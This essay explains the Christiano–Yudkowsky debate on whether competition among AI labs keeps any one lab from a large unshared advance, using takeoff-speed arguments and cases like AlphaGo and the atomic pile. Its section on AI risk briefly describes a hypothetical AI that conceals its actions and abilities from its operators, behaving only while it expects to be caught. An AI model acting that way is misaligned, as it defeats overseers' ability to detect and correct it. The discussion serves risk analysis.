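# The crowded-field argument: does competition between AI labs prevent any one lab from making a large unshared advance?

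## What the argument says, step by step

According to the crowded-field argument, when many capable, well-funded groups compete to reach the same goal in AI research, they use up the easy improvements early, and from then on no single group is likely to get far ahead of the others. The argument comes from a debate about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from having a modest influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Both sides expected a takeoff, but they disagreed about whether it would build up over years in many companies at once or start with a breakthrough in one place that left everyone else behind.

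The two main figures are Paul Christiano, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI and then founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to warn that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. Hanson expected a change spread over decades, like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected one that took between a few hours and a few years. A decade later, Christiano (2018) restated the gradual side in terms of economic growth in *Takeoff speeds*, predicting that world output would double over some four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate for outsiders, Scott Alexander (2022) says it now doubles about every 25 years. Christiano still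 gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. In September 2021 he and Yudkowsky argued over his essay in an online chat, published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Much of the chat was about what happens when many people are spending a lot of money on the same thing.

### The steps

Neither man wrote the argument out as a list. Assembled from Christiano's remarks and from Yudkowsky's attempt to restate them, it has five premises and a conclusion:

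1. A valuable goal attracts many capable groups. Once investors can see what a better AI system would earn, money and skilled people arrive, and the area becomes a *crowded field*: many capable, well-funded groups pursuing the same goal.
2. Those groups take the cheap improvements early. These are the "low-hanging fruit", easy to find relative to what they are worth, and in a crowded field somebody looks for them soon.
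3. What remains takes much work and gives small gains.
4. Rivals working on the same ideas reach them at about the same time.
5. Whatever one lab does find first, the others soon copy, by reading its papers, hiring its staff or studying its product.
6. So no lab holds a large *unshared advance* for long. An unshared advance is one that a lab has and its rivals can neither match nor copy for some time.

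Christiano's remarks bear mostly on the first three steps. He told Yudkowsky that projects at the state of the art had already taken the easy wins, and that pulling ahead is hard, though still possible, in an industry that invests hundreds of billions. Yudkowsky gave the clearest statement of the step about simultaneous discovery, which he restated to attack it. He said Christiano's view requires that several powerful actors already be investing in every profitable line of research as soon as it opens up. Yudkowsky thought this was false for most of the history of technology, where decisive advances often came from places that few people were watching. On copying, Christiano guessed that the chip designer Nvidia would lose the lead that let it charge what he took to be a tenfold markup, because Google had caught up so quickly with its own chips. He admitted that he had already been wrong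 once, when he expected Google to compete harder for that market.

The size of an advance and the time it stays with one lab are different quantities. A *jump* is an advance much larger than the recent trend on the same measure would predict. A *lead* is the time between one lab reaching a capability and the next lab reaching it. A week later, in a conversation with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, Christiano worked through an example of a jump from the board game Go. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, rated its best program of 2017 about 3,200 points above a system of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken sixteen years instead of five, which put the program eleven years ahead of the trend. Some of the gain came from extra computing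 power, and the rating method overstated the program's strength, but Christiano's best guess was still around ten years.

Simultaneous discovery and copying limit how long a lead lasts, while using up the easy gains limits how far ahead it puts a lab. A six-month lead on a steady trend is worth six months of progress, which rivals can tolerate, but one that follows a jump like the one in Go could be worth ten years of progress.

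Even if every advance is small, a lab could get far ahead by not sharing its advances. A lab that finds ten improvements of 10 per cent each, and shares none of them, ends up about 2.6 times ahead of a rival that found none. Chip manufacturing may be a real example. Yudkowsky pointed out that Taiwan's TSMC had "a bit of an unshared advantage" in 2021, and Intel had one before that, in an industry known for steady progress and for competitors who spend billions.

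### Three claims that come apart

Some people conclude from the argument that AI progress will be smooth, some that another lab would have found the same thing anyway, and some that no lab stays in front for long. These are three different claims, though they are easy to confuse. Suppose several labs compete on a test. The best score at any lab has been rising by 10 points a year, and Lab A now leads with 50.

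| What happens next | Is total progress smooth? | Do labs find the advance independently? | Is the lead short? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab B leaps from 30 to 60 in the first year, Lab C from 40 to 70 in the second and Lab A from 50 to 80 in the third, each with a trick that nobody else works out | Yes | No | No, a full year each time |
| Labs A and B hit on the same idea separately, and both score 90 in the same week | No, four years of progress in a week | Yes | Yes, a few days |
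| Labs A and B hit on the same idea separately, but for two years only A has enough chips to use it and score 90 | No | Yes | No |
| Lab A alone finds the idea and scores 90; Lab B hires two of its engineers and matches it six weeks later | No | No | Yes |

In the leapfrogging case, the industry's best score rises in a perfectly straight line from year to year, although every step is a 30-point leap by a single firm. The yearly best score alone does not show these leaps.

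In a further conversation between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, the researcher Carl Shulman argued from the history of technology, including computer science, that individual surprises average out by the law of large numbers when thousands or millions of people contribute. Good ideas have not come in lumps large enough to prevent this, he said. That is a good reason to expect smooth total progress, but a much weaker reason to expect short leads, since the total can be smooth even if one firm keeps most of the best contributions to itself.

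Smooth progress can also be fast. Alexander's later essay *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point but too steep to ski down safely. The essay discusses Tom Davidson's model, in which AI takes about three years, without any sudden jump, to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

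### Why it matters for AI risk

If no lab leaps ahead, dangerous abilities should appear first in weaker form, and in several places. Christiano writes in his essay that before you can train a really powerful AI, someone else can train a slightly worse one. Several AIs capable of clumsy cyberattacks would then come before one capable of a devastating attack, and people would already have seen them and reacted.

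Alexander argues that the best way to reduce the danger depends on the speed of takeoff. In a gradual takeoff, there is time to test systems slightly below human level and to involve governments, but the outcome depends on ordinary political and economic competition that nobody controls. In a sudden takeoff, there is little warning, and the theory of how to make AI safe has to be ready beforehand, without trial and error. However, a single group makes all the decisions, which could help if that group is sensible. So the slower the takeoff someone expects, the more they should work on steering governments and companies, and the less on getting every technical detail right in advance. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* goes further and argues that a gradual takeoff that begins soon might be the safest route to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI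 with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities.

Yudkowsky doubted that weaker versions would give much of a warning. He accepted that they would come first, but perhaps only two hours earlier. He also described a case in which the weaker version does nothing anyone would notice. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing from its operators behaves because it expects them to catch it, while one that can hide everything goes ahead and acts. A small improvement in the ability to conceal therefore takes what people see from nothing to a catastrophe.

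Crowding gives some reason to expect each advance to take longer than hours, if many labs are improving similar systems in small steps that each require a lot of work. AI that speeds up its own development might change that. Crowding doesn't help with concealment, because an AI that hides its abilities could look equally safe in every lab that has one.

When a dangerous ability appears in several places, more people can study it, but more people also have to be persuaded not to misuse it, and one cautious lab can't keep it out of the world by holding back. Alexander quotes a commenter, Raemon, who thinks the gradual world may be the more frightening of the two, because the situation keeps changing after anyone makes a plan for it.

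### What would count for and against each step

Counting labs and comparing their budgets mostly settles whether a goal has attracted many capable groups. Several labs with similar spending would support the premise, and one lab that outspends all the rest would count against it. A sudden, very large increase in spending would also count against it. Christiano said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if AI research went from $100 billion of spending in its entire history to $1 trillion in a single year.

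The counting goes wrong, though, if people define the field after they know where the jump came, so a fair test defines it beforehand. When DeepMind built AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, companies were investing billions in better software, as Yudkowsky noted, but no other team of that size and backing was trying to build a system just like it. AlphaGo was therefore a jump in a crowded field if the field is "software", but in a nearly empty one if the field is "Go programs".

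If groups take the cheap improvements early, each further improvement should cost more as spending accumulates, and big, cheap finds should turn up mainly in neglected areas. Christiano expected missing tricks to transform individual AI projects "all the time", but not the best systems. The argument would therefore be damaged if, after heavy investment had begun, a simple change that anybody could have tried for years lifted the world's best system well above its trend.

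Cotra framed whether only small gains remain as a question of how often someone finds an innovation that improves a technology a lot over what already existed, when people are already putting lots of resources into improving it. The argument is about what is likely, so a single such innovation would not refute it, but regular ones would.

Suppose two labs announce similar results a month apart. This could be simultaneous discovery or copying, and the timing alone is weak evidence for either. Dated drafts or experiment logs can distinguish the two if they show that the second lab had the idea before the first announced it. If the second lab started only afterwards, this is *fast following*, which means reaching a result soon after a rival by learning from the rival's success, hints, papers or outputs. The difference matters because secrecy can slow copying but can't stop other people from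 having the same idea.

Yudkowsky's restatement contains a usable test of the claim that labs make discoveries simultaneously. The claim would fail if somebody could spend $1 billion on computing power for the key path to advanced AI before anybody else had spent $100 million on it. A lead that lasts for years even though rivals know about it, want it and can pay for it would be evidence against the claim that labs copy each other's advances.

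The conclusion is the hardest part of the argument to check from outside, because release dates can differ from discovery dates. Christiano thought that the steps people see in AI's usefulness would depend on arbitrary decisions about when to release something. If two labs have equally good systems but only one has released its system, the public sees a lead that does not exist. More worryingly, a lab may keep a real advance for its own use while everyone outside sees a close race. The conclusion would be refuted if, for at least a year after a lab first got a large and valuable capability working internally, its best-funded rivals were trying to build the same capability and could not.

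## How competition uses up the easy gains

Christiano argued that making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, and that the bigger the reward for making it, the more people are already trying. He was a little more confident of the first claim, but he thought either could stop a small group from leaping ahead. If an advance takes hundreds of people several years, a small group can't make it quickly, even if nobody else is interested. If it takes only a clever idea, somebody else in a busy area has probably had the idea already. A small group could therefore leap ahead only with a very valuable idea that needs little work and that no other capable group has pursued.

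Yudkowsky agreed that progress often takes a lot of work, but he didn't think this was enough to support Christiano's conclusion. Some things take 20 people, or 200, and he thought core research teams often stop gaining from extra members at around 50. You would also have to believe that the work costs something like $100 billion, that several rivals will have invested $10 billion first, and that $10 billion already buys a good part of the benefit.

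In a 2018 essay, Christiano gave a reason to expect that earlier spending. Suppose a company can raise some sum of money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Christiano argued that six months before, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much for an AI that could merely transform the world, because its owner would collect six months of enormous profits. The same reasoning applies six months before that. Investors who think ahead therefore invest earlier and earlier, and the field is already crowded by the time anyone can build an AI capable of taking over.

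This assumes that a cheaper system with most of the same ideas can do much of the same job. Yudkowsky thought that was usually false. He argued that a predecessor with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95 per cent of the ability, and asked where the earlier company was that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's value. If only the complete design earns money, there are no early profits to attract competitors.

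### Diminishing returns

Christiano's remark that projects at the state of the art "have picked the low hanging fruit" was a reply to Yudkowsky's example of batch normalization, a technique that keeps the numbers passing through a neural network within a manageable range. Some networks hardly train without it, so somebody who has never heard of it can go from a useless system to a working one very quickly by learning it. A leading lab has no such gain left to make, because its engineers already know this technique and most others like it.

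Suppose that each doubling of the total work put into a problem improves the best system by the same amount. On a neglected problem that has had 10 person-years of work, a team of 15 working for two years adds another 30, which doubles the total twice. On a popular problem that has had 10,000 person-years, the same team raises the total by 0.3 per cent, or about 1/230 of a doubling. The team therefore produces more than 400 times as much improvement on the neglected problem as on the popular one, with the same talent.

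In an exchange with a commenter on the published debate, Christiano offered rough numbers for algorithms, though he didn't commit to a formula. Counting every doubling of speed equally, he guessed that about 10 per cent of the progress on problems people care about comes from big jumps and 90 per cent from fairly smooth improvement, with a lower share from jumps the more people care about the problem. The guess is partly circular, because he let the number of people working on a problem determine how large a step still counts as smooth.

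The commenter was thinking of methods for sorting a list. Insertion sort takes each item and finds its place among those already in order, so its work grows with the square of the list's length. Merge sort splits the list, sorts the parts and combines them, so its work grows only a little faster than the length. For a million items, merge sort needs roughly 10,000 times fewer comparisons. John von Neumann wrote down a merge sort in 1945, at the start of electronic computing. This fits Christiano's remark that people usually find a fairly good algorithm quickly and then improve it slowly.

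Competition may have had little to do with it. Mathematicians can prove that no sorting method based on comparing pairs of items does much better than merge sort, so after merge sort was invented in 1945, there was no other gain of that size to find, no matter how many people looked.

### From innovation to industry

Both men thought they disagreed partly about whether advanced AI would be more like an innovation or an industry. An innovation here is a new device or method that one inventor or small team gets to work. In an industry, thousands of people improve something that already makes money, and each year's progress is the sum of many contributions.

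Christiano claims that innovations rarely have a large effect while they are new, because they start out crude. The Wright brothers' aircraft, for example, needed a great deal of improvement before it was of much use, and he thinks this is also why so few people were working on the problem. As a device improves and begins to matter, more people work on it, and by the time it matters a lot, it has an industry around it.

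A new approach usually starts out worse than the one it will replace. He argued that in a small area, nobody pays attention until the new approach is ahead, so the change looks sudden. In a large area, people notice that it is improving faster and invest heavily in it well before it overtakes, so observers can see the change coming. He thought this was true of solar power, digital computers and early cars. He accepted that some private projects put in perhaps 20 person-years before announcing anything, and that their results look sudden from outside, but he thought such projects were becoming rarer in AI.

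Another commenter drew the opposite lesson from cars, arguing that few people fund a new technology while it is worse than the old one, so plenty of easy improvements remain when investment shifts to it. Crude cars existed for years without hurting the horse trade, and an investor in horses who relied on the rarity of such upsets would still have been caught off guard. The disagreement is about whether investment comes early enough to use up the easy gains while the technology is still too weak to matter much, or so late that those gains arrive in a rush when they matter most.

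Christiano thought that by 2021 AI had become a typical industry, growing fast and in an increasingly predictable way. AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, was a prototype that quickly changed people's minds. He thought more recent ideas were worth about as much as a modest increase in model size. He estimated that even the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was only about three times better than the older design it displaced, assuming researchers kept refining the older one. He saw progress in translation, self-driving cars and image recognition as long and laborious, with big jumps only where few people worked. He put spending on AI research at around $10 billion a year and expected it to grow into the trillions. A newcomer would then be competing with everything that this spending had already produced.

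Competition makes progress smoother only on the things competitors are trying to improve. Christiano writes in his essay that features of a technology that nobody is optimizing often change rapidly. He used this to explain the leap from chimpanzees to humans. Evolution wasn't selecting for general usefulness, so it could increase suddenly, whereas people building AI will be aiming at it directly. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows that a small change in design can open up a huge range of abilities, whether evolution or people are searching for improvements. Even on Christiano's account, an ability that no customer wants and no lab measures could jump in a crowded field.

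### AlphaGo as a test case

They argued about Go more than any other example. Before DeepMind, individuals and small teams wrote the Go programs, and a single programmer did most of the work on Zen, one of the strongest. From 1980, programs improved by about one stone (the traditional unit of handicap) a year, and by 2012 the best played like strong amateurs. DeepMind then put about 15 people on the problem, by Yudkowsky's count, and used far more computing power than any earlier project.

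Christiano first estimated the jump in handicap stones. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui came about four years after the 2012 programs and was four or five stones stronger, with one of those stones due to extra computing power, which is close to the old trend. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program that learned only from games against itself, was about eight stones stronger still. Christiano concluded that DeepMind had beaten the best humans only slightly earlier than the trend implied, but had then reached a level five or six years ahead of it.

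Later that day Christiano redid the calculation in Elo points, a scale on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent. The older Go programs had gained about 200 points a year, so the 3,200-point gap between the 2012 and 2017 programs put DeepMind eleven years ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least two years for extra hardware during play, and something more because ratings based on self-play exaggerate differences between the strongest programs. This lowered his estimate to between seven and nine years, but he then settled on about ten, which he agreed was "a lot bigger than 5". He also admitted that he had understated how much of the gain came before the match against Lee Sedol. This makes it harder to defend his earlier account, in which the program stayed close to the trend until it passed the best humans.

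*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, also measures a jump in years of past progress and leaves the choice of how to extend the past trend to judgement. That judgement mattered a lot with Go, where Christiano's estimate roughly doubled during one discussion, although the programs and the trend were the same. A gap of 3,200 points would also be too large to measure by playing the two programs against each other, because the weaker one would win only about one game in 100 million. The figure depends instead on a chain of ratings between them.

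Yudkowsky suspected that someone had searched, after the event, for a unit that made AlphaGo seem predictable. Christiano answered that the graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, and that his "stones" were fixed amounts of Elo. But Yudkowsky was right to press him on the numbers, since the second calculation produced a much larger jump than the first.

By the end they agreed the jump was large but still disagreed about its cause. Christiano attributed it to a large lab entering a field where individual programmers had held the record. Almost nobody had been paying for better Go programs, so cheap improvements were still available. He thought most reasonable ways of relating performance to research spending would have roughly predicted the result, but he didn't do the calculation and said he didn't know the history in much detail.

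Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go even though it contained little that was new to AI at the time. A steady supply of techniques therefore doesn't guarantee steady progress in what people can do with them. He also couldn't remember anyone in the field saying, a year beforehand, that AI was about to beat the top professionals. He said that people can always explain afterwards why an event was normal, and that he would have been impressed if Christiano had predicted this one.

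AlphaGo is weak evidence both for and against Christiano's view. The view allows for jumps in thinly funded fields, and Go was a neglected field. Showing that crowding prevents jumps requires examples of crowded fields where jumps didn't happen.

After the transcripts appeared, Christiano wrote that automated theorem proving had received little investment and probably had many easy gains left. Even so, he gave only about an 8 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. One miss at 8 per cent is weak evidence against a forecaster, and Yudkowsky had also thought the result unlikely. But the episode shows that the argument can help identify areas where easy gains remain without giving much idea of how far those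 gains will go.

### Does a crowd smooth progress, or does smooth progress draw a crowd?

The argument so far is that a crowd uses up the easy gains and leaves only small ones. A commenter on the conversation about Go argued that the causation runs the other way. If a field offers many small, profitable improvements, people don't need to be exceptionally clever to contribute, so many work in it. If it offers only a few large improvements, few people can make them and the field stays small. A crowd would then be a sign that progress is already smooth. The commenter concluded that the number of people working on AI shows what kind of progress is happening today, but isn't strong evidence against a sudden change later.

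The commenter was replying to someone who had proposed a simple model with two parameters. One is the field's *lumpiness*, or how much of total progress comes from a few large advances instead of many small ones. The other is the total effort going into discovery. For a given lumpiness, more effort makes progress smoother. But lumpiness may also affect how much effort a field attracts. If people avoid lumpy fields, progress in crowded fields will look smooth even if crowding does nothing to smooth it.

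Christiano's own comments partly answer this objection. He wrote that if a goal is obviously very valuable, many people will work on it, using whatever approaches they can see. On that view, people are attracted by the value of the goal rather than the supply of easy small steps. This seems plausible for AI, where investors are paying for what much better systems might earn. But it doesn't fully answer the objection, because investors also want results along the way, and it will be easier to raise money in a field with frequent small successes than in one with a breakthrough every 20 years.

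Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who joined a follow-up discussion, argued that we can forecast sudden jumps in AI without knowing why they are rare elsewhere. If new discoveries rarely have a large immediate effect in other fields, there is probably some reason for this, and without further information we should expect it to hold for AI too. If one technology in 20 had made a sudden jump, Shah would start with about a 5 per cent chance for AI and change that estimate only if something specific about AI justified it. AI Impacts reached a similar position. Its researchers found no argument that convinced them a large jump was more likely in AI than in technologies in general, where the rate is very low. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought such rates were nearly useless here, because the fact that the first telescope didn't take over the world is very little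 evidence about what a machine with general intelligence could do.

Shah's reasoning holds despite the objection, since a forecaster can use a correlation without knowing what causes what. But the direction of causation matters if the field is changing. Someone who thinks that crowded fields cause smooth progress can predict that new money will make AI progress smoother still, and should worry about bigger jumps if a government cuts the number of labs to two. Neither prediction follows if crowding is only a symptom of smooth progress.

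Comparing crowded fields with neglected ones can't settle this, because both accounts predict smaller advances in crowded fields. It would help to find cases where the number of researchers changed for reasons unrelated to the available ideas, such as a war, a new government programme or a collapse in the price of equipment. If advances then became smaller than in similar fields that got no such boost, crowding was probably the cause. But if the big advances had stopped before the newcomers arrived, the newcomers can't have used them up. To check this, researchers would need to measure individual advances, not just yearly totals.

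Chess offers a partial comparison with Go. The same neural-network methods reached chess soon after Go, but programmers had put far more work into chess engines, which also have detailed yearly ratings. Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether he expected neural networks to produce a noticeable jump in those ratings. Yudkowsky tentatively guessed that they would, and Christiano said the list he had found stopped too early to show their full effect. A much smaller jump in chess than in Go would support the idea that earlier work had used up the easy gains, but would not prove it, because chess engines may also have been closer to perfect play, which would leave less room for a jump however many people had worked on them.

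## When the decisive idea lies where few are looking

Christiano could explain the jump in Go by pointing out that almost nobody had been paying for better Go programs. Yudkowsky thought people could say the same after the next jump, because even well-funded fields contain neglected areas. In his view, many of the most important technologies came from such areas, where investment "wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap". *Overlap* is the extent to which competing groups work on the same specific approach, not just towards the same broad goal. Even if a trillion dollars went into AI research, the system that mattered could still be an odd prototype that only one team was building.

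### Prototypes at the edge of large fields

Yudkowsky compared the Wright Flyer with everything that people were then spending on better transport. In 1903 railway companies, shipyards and the first car firms were all trying to move people faster and more cheaply. Two bicycle makers from Ohio got a powered aeroplane into the air for about $1,000, and owning a railway gave nobody a head start in copying it. Yudkowsky pointed out that the Wrights' earlier machines weren't aeroplanes that flew at a fifth of the speed.

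Yudkowsky made the same comparison between the first atomic pile and all military research. Enrico Fermi's team built the pile in a squash court at the University of Chicago and started a self-sustaining chain reaction there in December 1942. In a pile, splitting uranium atoms release neutrons, which may split more atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If it is 0.999, a burst of neutrons shrinks to a little over a third of its size after 1,000 generations and eventually dies away. If it is 1.001, the burst is 2.7 times larger after 1,000 generations and about 22,000 times larger after 10,000. As Yudkowsky said, Fermi's team had an almost critical pile an hour before they had a critical one, but the almost critical pile was useless as a source of power.

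Christiano expected investors to crowd in early, attracted by the profits from slightly worse versions of a technology. But a nuclear pile just short of critical earns nothing, so it attracts no investors. Yudkowsky thought regulation could also keep investors away by removing those early profits. Biologists can already design a vaccine in a day but then wait years for permission to sell it, so an AI that designs one in an hour is worth little. Christiano answered that factories, solar panels, robots and chips left plenty of room for profit, and he doubted that every country would block them.

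In both examples, others were looking too. Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, was building a piloted aeroplane at the same time as the Wrights. With $50,000 from the US War Department, he was better funded than they were, but his last attempt fell into the Potomac nine days before they flew. Nuclear fission had been public knowledge since early 1939, and physicists in several countries saw that it might make a bomb, but only the United States spent enough to build one during the war.

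Christiano accepted that the atomic bomb was closer to Yudkowsky's picture than almost any other technology. But it took years and tens of billions of dollars, and he didn't think it was a coincidence that the country that built it accounted for about 35 per cent of the world's munitions spending. He thought that after a few more years and a few more tens of billions, the gain in destruction per dollar was significant but not enormous. By his own figures, though, the bomb project took only a couple of per cent of munitions spending, so nearly all the money in the field went to something else, as Yudkowsky's argument would suggest.

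Cotra noticed that Yudkowsky and Christiano were matching the first flight to different events in AI. Yudkowsky matches it to the arrival of general AI, and the earlier history of travel to everything before that. Christiano matches it to something like AlexNet in 2012, which would put AI now in the equivalent of the decades when aircraft became an industry. He would expect smooth progress in the cost per mile travelled, which many people were trying to reduce, but not in the height flown, which hardly anybody cared about. If Christiano's matching is right, the odd prototype has already arrived and the Wright Flyer isn't evidence against his view, but we can't tell from the history of aviation which matching is right.

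Yudkowsky's more recent example was AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. It startled specialists by combining techniques that only DeepMind seemed able to put together.

### Secrets

Yudkowsky borrowed the term *secrets* from Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal. Thiel thinks there are valuable truths that somebody could discover but that few people yet know or believe, and he calls these secrets. People who don't believe in secrets have no reason to look for them, and Thiel partly blames the loss of this belief for the decline in inventions outside software.

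Yudkowsky argued that Christiano's picture, in which powerful groups already invest in every profitable line of research, requires a world without secrets, at least about advanced AI. Yudkowsky had described such a world in his fiction, where investors work out the profits from a fast vaccine before any pandemic begins, so the factories already exist when one arrives. He complained that real governments were still not scrambling to build more vaccine factories eighteen months into Covid.

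He made a similar point about financial markets. He had been reading for weeks about the troubles of Evergrande, an indebted Chinese property company, before shares fell in September 2021 as it came close to collapse. If markets with so many traders react late, he asked, why should investors in AI, who are fewer and face higher barriers, react early and smoothly? The example is weak because world markets fell by only about 2 per cent, which he admitted was close to noise.

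Christiano hadn't read Thiel. He didn't deny that secrets exist, but he expected few big ones to be left in an area that many people had searched. Bensinger tried to explain this with the example of the Wright brothers, where everyone knew where the treasure was but also knew that it wouldn't make them rich. On this reading, a secret can survive if it is worth little to whoever finds it first, but the advances that matter for AI are worth a lot. The two men therefore disagreed about how quickly secrets disappear as their value rises.

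People who go looking for secrets have a mixed record. Elon Musk's repeated success with PayPal, SpaceX and Tesla is hard to explain by luck, though he is also one founder picked out of many thousands because he succeeded. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, observed that Thiel himself had backed many start-ups with grand plans, and that most of these plans failed or led to something much smaller.

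Yudkowsky had another reason to doubt that a crowded field guarantees close competitors. By his account, Steve Jobs could not find anyone 90 per cent as good as himself to take over Apple, even with almost unlimited money to offer and eight billion people in the world, all built to nearly the same design. Yudkowsky had spent years writing essays partly in the hope of producing people who could replace him, and judged that he had largely failed. If the most capable people are that far apart in ability, he saw no reason to expect a leading AI project to have rivals close behind it.

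The Jobs story came from his memory of a conversation, and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that Apple's share price looked very healthy without a second Jobs. Christiano didn't see why a pattern in individual talent should carry over to technologies, given how many records there are of how technologies improve. Labs can also hire each other's staff and build on each other's papers, so they can become alike more easily than people can.

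Yudkowsky accepted that the path to advanced AI might not be a secret. He could imagine reaching it through further work on an approach that had already made investors fortunes, or even, though less easily, on the one investors were currently rushing into. He admitted that his sense of history might be biased towards the more interesting cases, in which the crowd was slightly wrong. He added that one company can pull ahead even when the path is well known, as TSMC had in chipmaking. He objected that Christiano treated a world without secrets as the default, when only certain industries, with fierce competition and steady small gains, have looked like that.

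### Where does a field end?

The commenter who thought that smooth progress draws a crowd also saw that whether a field is crowded depends on how broadly it is defined. Before 1903, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. The Wright Flyer can therefore be said to have come from either a crowded field or a nearly empty one, and so can AlphaGo.

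The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose a small group discovers some Technology X and uses it to build an AI that transforms the world. A defender of Christiano could say afterwards that AI was crowded but Technology X wasn't, so the surprise fits the theory. Every new approach starts with few people, so this defence is always available, and a theory defended this way doesn't predict anything.

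The commenter considered defining the relevant field as AI for science, since an AI that transforms the world will have to be good at science. People are already building AI for science, so that field is crowded. But it is unclear why the field should be defined this way rather than more broadly or narrowly. Christiano may have had separate reasons to believe that existing methods were enough and that no Technology X was needed. If so, those reasons would support his conclusion, and the number of competitors would add little to them.

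Another commenter defended Christiano against the objection that start-ups often seem to find what large companies missed. The commenter argued that the comparison should include the start-ups that fail. If start-ups as a whole earned 100 per cent while the rest of the economy earned 5 per cent, investors would be overlooking a large opportunity. If the average is 10 per cent, the successful start-ups' gains are an ordinary reward for taking risks.

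This is a good test of whether investors neglect whole areas, but it can't show that advances are small. Suppose 100 companies raise $1 million each, 99 fail, and the last ends up worth $110 million. The investors together have made 10 per cent, but one company is worth 110 times what it raised. The first commenter made the general objection that expected progress can follow a smooth curve while actual progress jumps.

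Christiano relied more on his earlier point that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one. If that is right, it matters less where anyone draws the boundary, because an observer can plot both approaches on the same graph and see two continuous lines heading for the point where they cross. The first commenter partly agreed, and guessed that a new idea usually changes the line's slope more than its height. Someone else doubted that it usually changes even the slope. The chip designer Jim Keller has described Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, as a series of separate ideas, each of which works for a while and then needs replacing.

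However, this kind of graph may give little warning. The commenter thought Technology X was unlikely to appear in the next year but wouldn't be very surprised to see it within ten. Christiano held a similar view. He thought AI could well look fairly different within 20 years, though probably not within five. A forecaster who predicts no change each year can therefore be right in most years and still miss the change that matters. An AI might also be dangerous as a laboratory prototype, long before it becomes a product that outsiders can compare with other products.

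Some technologies overtake older ones without gradually closing the gap on the measure people are watching. In 1919 the first non-stop aeroplane flight across the Atlantic took less than 17 hours, when the fastest liners needed more than four days. The first aeroplane crossing of any kind, made in stages by a US Navy flying boat only a few weeks earlier, had taken more than a week, so nobody could have predicted the change from a graph of crossing times. Someone who plotted the range of aircraft could have seen it coming, but a shipping company had little reason to plot that.

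Christiano also argued that surprises from areas where few people are working happen sometimes but make up a minority of progress. He said that start-ups making sudden progress towards a technological goal account for a very small share of the total, however one measures it. Another participant noted that even the most successful start-ups are small compared with the world economy, and that none had yet reached a value of a trillion dollars in under ten years.

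The first commenter replied that an average can hide the advances that matter most. The atomic bomb might look like a modest step when averaged over every kind of military technology, but its effect on the world was enormous. The objection is strong for anyone worried about a single catastrophic system, because a method can be right about most progress and wrong about that system. Christiano allowed for this by giving a 10 to 20 per cent chance to the kind of world Yudkowsky imagined, and he asked whether that was really so confident.

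### What competition can't rule out

AI research would be efficient if investors had funded every approach that looked promising given what anybody knew. Bensinger argued that a breakthrough could still come unexpectedly, because even a perfectly efficient market can't reflect a fact of nature that nobody has discovered.

He gave the example of the atomic bomb as seen from 1800. Building one took rare materials, many scientists and huge factories, but only because of the physics. If the physics had been different, one person might have done it quietly, as Andrew Wiles worked in secret for seven years on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Studying the arms trade of 1800 would not have revealed whether a bomb would need a huge project or one person. The commenter who invented Technology X made a similar point about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. If physics had allowed it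 to create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, its small cost as a share of world output would not have protected anyone.

Shah agreed that efficiency alone couldn't exclude such a discovery, but he still started from how rare sudden jumps are in other fields. He gave the example of Alice, about whom we know only that she has a home in the United States. Judging only by other people, we should put the chance that she has hidden a fake skeleton in it at less than 10 per cent. Learning that she runs a haunted house every Halloween should raise that estimate a lot. Shah hadn't yet seen a fact about AI that justified a change of that size.

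Bensinger thought everybody already knew that humans took over the world and can do biochemistry and particle physics with brains that evolved for neither. He argued that once you know a machine will have the same ability, relying on the record of other technologies is like worrying that a bookshop won't have your book because most shops don't sell books.

Shah and Bensinger disagreed about whether general intelligence would be new to AI in the way that nuclear physics was new to explosives. Nobody expects anything special when ordinary bombs first become big enough to demolish a football stadium. Shah agreed that a bomb based on new physics is different and should make people less sure of the usual pattern, but he saw no reason to think the human brain was a different kind of thing from existing neural networks. Bensinger was willing to believe that advanced AI would be mostly a bigger version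 of current systems, but only if evidence about computers and brains supported that view.

Ngo thought we could still learn something about researchers from past technologies. If great leaps of insight are rare, then advanced AI is more likely to come by a route that doesn't need one. Bensinger replied that we can't infer from this how powerful the result will be. Both points seem right. The record of small teams beating large fields is evidence about who will build a technology first, but much weaker evidence about what it will do once it works. The crowded-field argument depends on both questions, because it holds only if rivals are close together and the step from one system to the next is small.

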